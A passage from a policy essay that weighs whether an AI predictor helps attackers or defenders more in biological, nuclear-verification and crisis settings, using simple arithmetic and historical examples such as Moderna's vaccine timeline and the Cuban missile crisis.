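Suppose that a predictor multiplies the number of successful biological attacks by m, and that better vaccines and treatments prevent a share d of the deaths from each. Expected deaths change by a factor of m × (1 − d), so they fall only if

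d > 1 − 1/m

If the predictor doubles the number of successful attacks, defenders have to prevent more than half of the deaths for the total to fall. If it increases successful attacks tenfold, they have to prevent more than 90%. If a guarded predictor increases them by only a fifth, preventing 17% would be enough. Tiered access is therefore valuable even if the predictor is very good for defence.

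Defenders also have more to do than attackers after a predictor gives them a good answer. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing it and getting approval took until December. A predictor that only sped up the design would have saved very little time. It would have helped more by correctly predicting which doses would work and which side effects to look for, though regulators would still have wanted trials. An attacker doesn't need regulatory approval but needs laboratory skill, which a predictor may not provide.

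Detection and verification may be easier places to benefit. The roundtable's lower-risk uses include sorting satellite images, spotting anomalies, finding software flaws and supporting verification. Suppose inspectors want to find 10 secret enrichment sites among 10,000 industrial buildings, using a predictor that flags 90% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. It would flag about 109 buildings, only 9 of them secret sites. That error rate would be dangerous in a missile warning system, but inspectors could visit all 109 buildings. They would still miss one site, and governments might let them see less if better analysis revealed more military secrets.

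A predictor could also help leaders in a crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI would be most useful for mapping many plausible ways a conflict could escalate, with the costs and risks of each, since it can't reliably forecast how a war will end. Such a map might have shown Kennedy's advisers that Soviet troops in Cuba could already have nuclear warheads, which American intelligence never confirmed. But a leader looking for a way to win a nuclear war could ask for the same map.
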